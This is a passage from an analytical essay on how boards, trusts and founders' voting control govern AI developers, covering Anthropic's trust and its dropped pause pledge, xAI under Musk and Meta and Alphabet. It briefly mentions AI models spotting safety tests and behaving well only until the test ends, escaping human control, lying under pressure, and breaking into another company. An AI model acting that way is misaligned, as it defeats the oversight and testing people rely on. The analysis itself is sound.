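The trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without its trustees' consent, as they explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This was a sensible precaution for an untested design, because a trust that nobody could correct might do lasting damage. But the critique on LessWrong objected that outsiders didn't know how large the majority had to be. If Google and Amazon, both big investors, could reach it with a few others, the trustees would have had little real power over those investors.

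The worry about investors lasted until the share sale. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, described a Harvard Law paper that raised the same danger and argued that guardians of a company's mission can backfire. The founders' 50.1% has since made outside investors alone much less likely to overrule the trust, but it has also given the people the trust oversees more power to do so. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them.

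The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that employees often won't disagree with a company's founders, so they may not be a useful check on them. Like OpenAI's staff, Anthropic's employees own shares, and many may feel loyal to its founders. In a crisis, the trustees might have a good case and still lose both votes.

Dario Amodei could reduce this risk by publicly promising his staff that he would not resist if the board decided to remove him, and by asking them not to resist either. No one could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing, and employees would know before any crisis that supporting the board was not a betrayal.

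Outsiders have found the trust hard to judge because its rules were secret for so long. As late as October 2026, loops could not find the trust agreement or a second contract, the "Voting Agreement", which might restrict how the trustees appoint directors. The Wall Street Journal made the same complaint a few days before the prospectus came out.

Fortune reported that the founders' power lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year, so a hostile buyer would find it hard to replace the board quickly. The trust would become much more powerful relative to everyone else, so the choice of trustees matters more in the long run than it does today.

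### From alignment research to central banking

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the original members had expertise in most of these fields. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee, brought expertise in AI safety as an alignment researcher. Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah led global health organisations, and Zachary Robinson came from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money.

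Of these five, only Shah, who chairs the trust, was still a trustee in August 2026. The other two trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. Bernanke's experience is relevant because a central banker has to act on incomplete evidence while powerful companies insist that nothing is wrong. He has also praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

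But none of the three is a specialist in machine learning, so they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a safety test was convincing, or whether a model had behaved well only because it recognised the test. Christiano, the trustee best able to judge such evidence, left in 2024. TheZvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in 2026, and Anthropic announced his appointment along with Robinson's departure. By August he had left the trust for a job in Anthropic's management, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The rules keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company, but a trustee who might want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with management.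 There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did. A waiting period of a year or two between serving on the trust and working for the company would remove the doubt.

### The board's safety and risk committee

At the time of the October filing, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust appointed both. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company has to test a product in stages, look for rare side effects and report problems after it goes on sale. It also needs a regulator's approval, so Narasimhan is used to a process in which his own company's confidence in a product isn't enough to put it on the market.

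Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors before he worked in Donald Trump's first White House. He knows how large organisations and governments behave under pressure, which would help in a crisis like the one over the Hugging Face breach.

Neither of these directors has a background in AI research. They could ask whether a test was large enough or who had checked it, but they might not notice that it measured the wrong thing. Kolter and Christiano could spot such a problem at OpenAI. Drug trials are also an imperfect guide to AI testing, because an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently until the test ends, which a patient's body does not do. The empty seat on Anthropic's board offered a chance to add a director with technical knowledge while keeping both men.

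It is unclear whether this committee can stop a model. OpenAI's agreement with California gives OpenAI's committee that power, but no comparable rule for Anthropic's committee is public.

### The end of the pledge to pause

The clearest test of this structure came in February 2026, before the share sale, when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough.

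The promise dated from the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and assigned safeguards to each. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic did not have, the company would hold it back and stop training stronger ones until the safeguards were ready. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

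The 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself against them, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay development, but only if it believes that it is well ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

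Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could be used to attack power grids, and the company's security was too weak to stop thieves from stealing it. The old policy required Anthropic to stop until its security was good enough, while the new one requires it to describe the danger in a risk report but lets it continue if a rival is close behind.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A model might do well on quick tests of biological knowledge, but a proper laboratory study took so long that a stronger model would be ready before the results were. Second, no single company could provide some of the safeguards at the highest levels, such as protection against the best-resourced government hackers. Third, governments had not made competitors follow similar rules, and if careful companies stopped while careless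 ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its rivals raced ahead.

The first two reasons are strong arguments for revising the policy. A threshold that nobody can measure offers little protection, and a rule that forces a company to stop also gives it an incentive to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Admitting uncertainty in a regular report may be more honest. But neither reason required Anthropic to drop the pledge, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still wait until it knows.

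The third reason is therefore the one that matters for the pause, and the old policy already covered it. Since 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Anthropic could have used its own clause when a particular rival compelled it to, and explained each use. Instead it changed the policy so that it would normally continue and would delay only in exceptional cases.

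That reversal shifts the burden of proof to Anthropic researchers who want to delay a model. They are now in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, because the company's promise applies only if its leaders accept that the danger is significant and that the company is far enough ahead.

### Who approved the change

Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Kaplan, the responsible scaling officer, were both founders. Amodei also sat on the board, as did Daniela Amodei, another founder. The trust's appointees made up at most half of the board until April, when they became a majority.

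The trustees' advice is not public, so it is not known whether they objected, agreed or asked for changes. They could only advise, and a trustee who strongly opposed the revision could have done little except complain or appoint different directors later. A trust that chooses directors has real influence over a company's general direction but little over a single decision that the existing directors support.

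The new policy expands the trustees' role by requiring them to approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk. This makes them a check on the policy's most tempting argument, that one more dangerous model adds little to the danger from everyone else's. The argument works fairly well for misuse, since a criminal who can already use one company's model gains little from a second, but it works badly for models that escape human control. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of such an accident, each can say that it adds only about one percentage point, but together they create a risk of nearly 5%. The trustees would need to identify whether the risk they were approving came from misuse or from loss of control.

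### What critics said

Critics saw the revision as the loss of the one promise that could have required Anthropic to sacrifice something. Chris Painter of METR, the research organisation that later investigated OpenAI's agents, had seen a draft and found the change understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The assessed risk could be slightly higher in each successive risk report and still be judged acceptable, which would be an example of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance.

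Employees, customers and officials had relied on the old pledge when they judged Anthropic, and the company had used the policy to encourage other developers to adopt their own. If Anthropic can withdraw a promise once it becomes hard to keep, people have less reason to trust its remaining promises, including the one to delay when it is in the lead.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that stops alone might only lose customers and influence to less careful competitors. The unilateralist's curse lends some support to this argument. But OpenAI paused in August 2026, and TheZvi still thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI that quarter, which is evidence against the idea that stopping alone is ruinous. However, a pause that lasts until a safeguard exists could be much longer than OpenAI's.

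Competition best explains why Anthropic ended the pledge, and the company says so. The need for a sounder policy explains why it added regular reports and outside reviews. Shared rationalisation is harder to establish. The founders had long believed that the world is safer if careful companies are among the leaders, so an argument against stopping alone would have seemed natural to all of them. The argument also suited a company that would raise $65 billion within about three months. That does not make it wrong, and only a record of the discussions would show whether anyone made a serious case for keeping the pledge.

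### Calls for the whole industry to slow down

After dropping its own pledge, Anthropic argued more openly for a collective one. On 4 June 2026 its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI Builds Itself*, which argued for a pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier. The institute reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much each day as in 2024. Both figures are reasons to worry about the pace of progress, but they are also attractive to investors.

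In September Dario Amodei discussed the subject in an essay, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, Altman endorsed a call for the industry to slow down, so the heads of the two best-known developers publicly agreed. This was unusual, but it required little of either of them. If five companies each promise to slow down when the others do, all five can continue at full speed without breaking their promises.

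According to TheZvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would act alone on only one part of the plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The rest would have to apply across the industry. That commitment is still useful, because companies can't rely on an agreement to slow down unless somebody can check that the others are keeping it. Evaluators inside a developer could do that, and could also see evidence that management had left out of a report. Boeing's directors and OpenAI's safety committee both lacked such a source. The commitment's value will depend on whether the evaluators can speak to the trustees and the public without the company's permission.

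According to TheZvi, however, Anthropic's business plan is centrally to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Companies write such documents with lawyers and investors in mind, so the tone is weak evidence of what the founders believe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic does warn investors that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests.

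Anthropic's spending gives a better idea of the pressure it is under. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the quarter that ended in September, largely because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power. Its commitments to buy more came to $895.4 billion. Much of this computing power serves customers rather than training new models, so the spending doesn't prove that the essay was insincere. But Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing fast to pay these bills, and a long pause would make that very hard.

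Since the essay was published, Anthropic has added text on AI safety to its prospectus and completed its share sale. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but a falling share price could influence the founders because it would reduce their employees' wealth and make raising more money more expensive.

### Seven founders who left together

The founders seem at first to be the kind of close-knit group that Janis considered prone to groupthink. They left OpenAI together, some of them have known each other for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister. All seven were still at the company five years after they started it. They own almost equal numbers of shares and vote together through one company. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good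 for humanity, and may not ask the right questions about it.

Closeness alone is poor evidence that a group will decide badly, though, because in the experiments on groupthink, friends decided no worse than strangers. Old friends may find it easier to tell each other they are wrong. Zhu also found less polarisation on American boards whose directors were similar.

The way the group formed is more concerning. Anyone at OpenAI who thought nobody should build powerful AI had no reason to join, so the founders already agreed on the most important question, that a careful company should compete at the frontier. Discussing a pause could therefore push them further towards the view they share, even if everyone speaks freely.

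The co-founders have some protection against a dominant leader. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC and nearly the same number of shares as each of the others, so four colleagues could outvote him. Altman never faced such a group at OpenAI. This protection matters because the influence of leaders who push their own view is the part of Janis's groupthink theory with the best experimental support. But Amodei is also chief executive of the company where the other founders work, which may make them slower to oppose him than the voting rules suggest.

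Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture, but almost any company selling shares would describe itself favorably. Public disagreement by its staff is better evidence, and there has been some. For example, a safety researcher resigned with an open letter in the month of the policy change. Such disagreement shows that people at Anthropic can form a different view and say so, but not that the founders listen to them or argue among themselves.

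Anthropic's seven co-founders broke with a powerful group when they left OpenAI, but each had six allies, and dissent is much easier with support. None of them has publicly opposed the February revision of the safety policy. They may have argued about it in private for months, or all found the same reasoning persuasive from the start.

The public evidence fits shared belief better than groupthink in Janis's sense, which would require signs that founders had doubts and kept them quiet. Shared belief can do as much harm if it is wrong, and encouraging the founders to speak up would not correct it, because they would already be saying what they think. They would need to hear from someone who did not start out sharing their view and had enough power that they could not ignore the objection. The seventh director could be that person, if the trust nominates someone willing to argue for a pause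 and the founders' committee agrees.

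## xAI and control by a single founder

Elon Musk has had the final word at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, since he set the company up in Nevada in March 2023. Its state filing listed him as the only director. At Anthropic, by contrast, four of the seven founders have to agree on how to vote their controlling share.

### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

xAI began as a benefit corporation, a form much like the one OpenAI and Anthropic use. Nevada law required an outsider to assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and xAI had to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Fan and Nguyen name concern about AI safety as one reason for the structure.

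xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its own departure from its nonprofit aims. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites the state's records. Even xAI's lawyers still described it as a benefit corporation a year later. The change probably made little difference to xAI's decisions, because outsiders generally can't enforce a benefit corporation's duties and Musk controlled the company anyway. The yearly report is the greater loss, since anyone could have read it.

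Musk then combined xAI with two of his other companies. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, treats both mergers as deals "between entities under common control". The SpaceX merger may have improved oversight, at least formally, because xAI now belongs to a listed company with outside directors and published accounts.

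### Musk's votes and SpaceX's board

SpaceX sold Class A shares to the public in June 2026. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX calculated that Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the sale. Epstein, in *Public Company, Private Control*, puts Musk's share of the equity at 42.5%.

Two other rules protect Musk. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight or nine. Musk holds about 94% of Class B, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, so he could lose his majority of all votes and still choose most of the board. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as director, chair or chief executive. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of fund overseers complained in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

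The second rule is unusual even among companies with supervoting shares. In *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk says that the board normally decides whether to remove a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who disagrees has to replace the board. OpenAI's directors had too little support when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but they had the legal power to do it, which SpaceX's directors lack.

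Shareholders can't easily go to court either. According to Mint, a Texas rule requires investors to hold at least 3% of the stock between them to sue, and SpaceX requires arbitration in place of class actions. SpaceX's valuation passed $2.1 trillion after its share sale, and 3% of that is $63 billion. At Tesla, a shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's pay and won, although Musk got the pay back on appeal. An oversight claim like the one against Boeing's directors would be much harder to bring at SpaceX.

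SpaceX defends the arrangement by calling Musk a driving force behind its growth and innovation. In 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", a limit that SpaceX's rules do not contain.

The board had eight members after a resignation in November 2026.

| Director | Background | Connection to Musk or xAI |
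|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founder, chair and chief executive | |
| Gwynne Shotwell | SpaceX's president | Works for Musk |
| Antonio Gracias | Private equity | His firm leases computing equipment to xAI; former Tesla director |
| Luke Nosek | Venture capital | Co-founded PayPal, where Musk also worked |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Venture capital | Long-serving Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | Venture capital | Observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 |
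| Steve Jurvetson | Venture capital | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 |
| Roelof Botha | Venture capital | Musk hired him at PayPal in 2000 |

SpaceX counts the last five as independent, which gives its board an independent majority that the stock exchange doesn't require. All five have known Musk or his companies for well over a decade. That doesn't necessarily make them poor overseers, but they also need Musk's votes to keep their seats.

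Their expertise is mostly in investing. Nosek sat on the board of the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it, and Glein and Jurvetson trained as engineers, but none of the eight specializes in AI safety. Gracias has a large commercial interest in xAI. His firm's three equipment leases commit xAI to pay about $20.2 billion in total, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A pause in training wouldn't cancel those payments, though it could reduce demand for a fourth lease.

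SpaceX's prospectus provides for two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and leaves oversight of the most significant risks to the full board. Boeing had a similar arrangement before the 737 MAX crashes. SpaceX's board can create more committees, and in the autumn it formed one to consider a merger with Tesla. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee at SpaceX could at least demand reports, but Musk could replace any member who used them against him.

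The director who resigned, Donald Harrison, was a Google executive. The News International's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board after decade* reports Musk's explanation that Harrison had too many conflicts of interest with Google's parent company, Alphabet. SpaceX said there had been no disagreement. Musk's explanation is plausible because Google competes with xAI. The resignation also means the board has lost a member whose career depended on someone other than Musk.

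### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok answers users in public on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the instructions that Grok receives with each question. They had told it to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When the post was extremist, Grok's answer was too. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI withdrew it and temporarily stopped Grok's written replies. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with its users.

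xAI had already had a warning. In May, an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, either nobody reviewed the new instructions or the reviewers saw no problem with them.

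Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he also gave warnings inside the company. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that they had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, and feared that Grok could inflame discrimination or help people make weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026). No court has tested Kim's allegations.

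xAI did not say who had approved the instructions. Musk set the general direction, since he had complained in June that Grok repeated what the established media said and promised to change it. But there is no reason to think he wanted this result, which came the day before xAI launched a new model. Carelessness and missing information explain the incident fairly well. xAI corrected it within a day and without an order from any regulator, although the posts were already spreading across X by then.

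### Sexualised images of real people

The second case took much longer to correct. In late December 2025, X gave users a simple way to have Grok edit any picture posted there. People used it to undress women in photographs, and some of the images showed children.

This use of the tool was foreseeable. The previous August, journalists had found that a "spicy" setting in Grok's video generator produced nude footage of a famous singer even though they had not asked for nudity, and consumer groups had called for an investigation.

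On 9 January X limited the image tool to paying subscribers but did not change the tool itself. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Later that day, about three weeks after the editing feature appeared, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The dates suggest that outside pressure produced the correction. The correction was also incomplete. In February, Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* still described sexual images of children as a major problem on X.

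Musk said he was not aware of Grok making any naked images of minors, that Grok was meant to refuse illegal requests, and that xAI fixed any failure at once. He also accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. That remark gives some support to an anonymous former employee's claim that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Futurism offers another, commercial explanation, that adult content is xAI's way of keeping up with stronger competitors.

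Missing information explains this case much less well than the first. At Boeing and NASA, bad news didn't reach the top, but Musk was discussing the images in public while the tool was still running. He controlled both the company that made Grok and the network where the pictures spread, and he was the one person who could have switched the feature off that day. It isn't known who designed the feature or whether anyone at xAI objected to it before the launch, but the decision to leave it running for those weeks was ultimately his.

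### Safety staff and the safety framework

By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left. Musk wrote that a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution" had meant parting with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Two former employees told The Verge that many staff had become disillusioned. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that people survived there by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

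Both sources were anonymous and had recently left xAI, so they may have had grievances. Both also complained that xAI was always trying to catch up with its competitors, a reason to leave that is unrelated to safety. "Zero" is also an exaggeration, because Kim's complaint describes his work on Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the July incident. But the remark about survival describes a more specific problem than a shortage of staff. If it is accurate, employees had learned not to object, and Musk would hear few warnings even with nobody between him and the engineers.

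xAI does have a safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline of May for a final version, and released one in August. That version covers malicious use, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. One of its tests measures how often a model under pressure says something it has otherwise indicated is false, and xAI's limit for release was half the time. A model that lied in 49% of trials would pass.

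Neither Grok incident clearly falls under these rules, since hateful posts and sexual images are different kinds of harm from those the rules cover. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how xAI would treat a model that could help build a weapon. They are some evidence of its ordinary habits, such as whether it tests a change before millions of people can use it.

### Musk's warnings about AI

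Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other head of an AI developer. He has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% to 20%, and testified in his suit against OpenAI that he feared a "Terminator outcome", as Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* recounts. In March 2023, within weeks of founding xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2024 he supported a California bill to regulate such models, though most large developers opposed it.

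On 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026) reproduces both his post and Altman's. Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, but Musk made no commitment about xAI in his post.

Musk's conduct is compatible with sincere fear of AI in at least two ways. He may think that others will build dangerous AI whatever he does and that he would handle it better, which is roughly what Anthropic's founders believe about themselves. He may also fear a different danger from the one his critics see. SpaceX's prospectus describes Grok as "truth-seeking", and someone who believes that an AI trained to be polite will learn to lie could see looser restrictions as a safety measure. That belief might explain the instructions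 of July 2025, but it doesn't justify a tool that undresses strangers in photos.

Musk's financial and competitive incentives conflict with his warnings. SpaceX tells investors that its market in AI could be worth $26.5 trillion. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that his pay depends partly on SpaceX reaching a value of up to $7.5 trillion and on building enormous data centres in space. A general slowdown would also help a developer that was behind, because it would hold back the leaders too. Musk's support for one is therefore weak evidence that he would slow down if his competitors did not.

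Yet Musk could slow down alone more easily than Altman or Amodei could. Altman answers to a foundation's board, and Amodei needs the support of other founders and directors. No shareholder could outvote Musk if he stopped training, though stopping would be expensive for him. He holds 42.5% of SpaceX's equity, so he would lose about $42 billion for every $100 billion fall in the company's value.

### Does single control widen the range of outcomes?

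Some people see hope in a founder having complete control. The founder presumably doesn't want to die, and in an emergency could stop a project that a large bureaucracy would continue because nobody in it had the authority to end it. But the founder could also go ahead when every colleague thought it reckless. On this view, one person's control makes outcomes more extreme in both directions, as research on powerful chief executives found for share returns.

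If five directors estimate a danger and their errors are independent, the error in their average is typically 1/√5, or about 45%, of the error one of them would make alone. Groups that polarise or defer to a leader lose some of that advantage.

Control by one person can lead to safer or riskier decisions than a committee would make, and it raises the average risk if a reckless owner can add more risk than a cautious one can remove. Suppose a cautious owner lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, a reckless owner raises it by one, and a committee leaves it unchanged. If either kind of owner is equally likely, single control makes no difference on average. But the reckless owner may have the larger effect, because releasing a dangerous model exposes everybody, while rivals can continue when one developer pauses. If the reckless owner adds four points instead of one, single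 control raises the risk by 1.5 points on average.

The main objection is that this assumes the committees would do tolerably well. If they are all moving toward disaster at the same moderate pace, an unusual owner could be the better gamble. That argument depends on owners who would use their power to stop development, and people who start AI companies are already selected for their willingness to build the technology.

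xAI can't settle the matter, because a range of outcomes needs more than one case. It is also younger than its main rivals and tied to a social network where its failures are instantly visible, so not every difference between it and them comes from Musk's votes. OpenAI had far more committees in 2026, and its models still broke into another company.

xAI shows that control by one person can fail even when that person is well informed. In January 2026 Musk knew about the problem and had the power to end it, but the company stopped the edits only after governments had begun investigating and blocking Grok. There is no comparable public example of Musk holding back an xAI model that his staff or investors wanted to release, though he may yet provide one. He went from signing a call for a pause to building a competitor within months and could reverse himself just as fast, but nobody else at SpaceX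 has the votes to hold him to either position.

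## Meta and Google, two companies controlled by founders' votes

Musk's record at xAI doesn't show the effect of his votes separately from that of his judgment, because nobody else has ever held those votes. Meta and Google make a better test because founders control a majority of the votes at both companies, through shares that carry ten votes each, but only Meta's founder runs his company. Google's two founders have handed its management to someone else.

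### Who holds the votes

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, reports that Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes. Nearly all of them come from 342 million Class B shares, which make up about 13.5% of the company's stock. Zuckerberg is also chief executive and chairs the board. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so its directors could legally dismiss him, whereas SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. But every seat on Meta's board is up for election each year, and Zuckerberg could replace any directors who voted against him.

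Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Neither has a majority alone, so they control the company only when they vote together. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both men as directors. In 2026 Alphabet asked shareholders to add 200 million Class C shares, which carry no votes, to its stock plan. Paying staff in these shares does not dilute the founders' votes.

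| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling founders | Mark Zuckerberg | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Their share of the votes in 2026 | 60.8% | 52.7% |
| Chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg | Sundar Pichai |
| Board chair | Mark Zuckerberg | John Hennessy |
| Independent directors | 11 of 12 | 7 of 10 |

Meta's outside directors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the heads of Stripe, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship. None is an AI researcher. The board's audit and privacy committee, created in June 2025, is responsible for generative AI, along with accounting, tax, privacy, cybersecurity and the wellbeing of young users. It met five times that year. Meta's description of the committee doesn't mention the power to halt a model, which OpenAI's safety committee has. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to oversee legal, policy,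 reputational and operational risks.

### Research on supervoting shares

Founders usually defend supervoting shares as protection from investors who care only about the next few quarters, and some evidence supports them. *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) found that companies with two classes of shares faced less short-term pressure than similar companies with one. In principle, a founder with that protection could delay a dangerous model even if the share price fell.

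Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control can be useful early on, but argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that it becomes more harmful over time. The founder's skills may no longer suit the business. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the loss from their mistakes but still have strong reasons to keep control. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that supervoting shares expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

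A founder who controls a company's votes but owns a small share of it can benefit from a project that hurts shareholders as a whole. Suppose a project would cost shareholders $1 billion but is worth $200 million to the founder in ways they don't share, such as prestige. A founder who owns half the company would lose $500 million and drop the project. One who owns 13.5% would lose only $135 million and come out $65 million ahead. Harm to people outside the company doesn't enter this calculation unless they can sue or the government steps in.

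Data on company value broadly fit the argument about age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared companies that had supervoting shares with similar ones that did not. The founder-controlled companies were worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), Kim and Michaely found that older companies with two share classes also had lower profit margins and were less innovative than their counterparts. Founders choose their share structure, so some of these differences may come from the kind of founder who can demand extra votes. The averages also describe Google and Meta poorly. Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, and both are still among the most valuable companies in the world.

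None of these studies measured safety. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) provides the nearest evidence on conduct. In it, Masulis, Wang and Xie found that chief executives were paid more and made worse acquisitions as the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened. This suggests that insiders with few checks on them act partly for their own benefit. The finding is only weak evidence of how such companies would handle dangerous AI models, so the records of Meta and Google matter more here.

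### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

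Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers.

Missing information does not explain the approval itself well, because the rule was written down with examples and several departments had signed off on it. Each department may have read only the parts of the long document that concerned it, but people still had to write and accept the passage on children. It is not publicly known whether the directors ever heard of the rule. The committee responsible for generative AI was two months old when Reuters published its report.

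There is also no public evidence that Zuckerberg read the document, though he had allegedly made his general wishes known. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), which a shareholder group wrote to win votes against Meta's board, cites an April 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation. According to this account, Meta loosened its chatbots' safeguards to attract more use, and Zuckerberg overruled staff who objected. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the Journal was right, the people who reviewed the rules may have known what their chief executive preferred, and the experiments on groupthink suggest this would have narrowed their discussion.

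The rules could have a purely commercial explanation. Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, and a chatbot that people enjoy talking to keeps them on its apps. Even so, someone at Meta had to decide how much risk to children the extra use was worth, and nobody outside the company has seen who made that decision.

### Votes on child safety

Shareholders had asked Meta for more information about children's safety for years before the Reuters report. Proxy Impact counts four proposals, one a year from 2021 to 2024, that failed despite winning between 54% and 59% of the votes not controlled by management. Zuckerberg's votes defeated the 2023 proposal, which asked Meta to set child safety targets and publish an annual report on whether its measures worked. It received 16% of all votes and 54% of those not controlled by management, according to Proxy Preview's *2023 ESG Proxy Vote Alerts*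 (2023).

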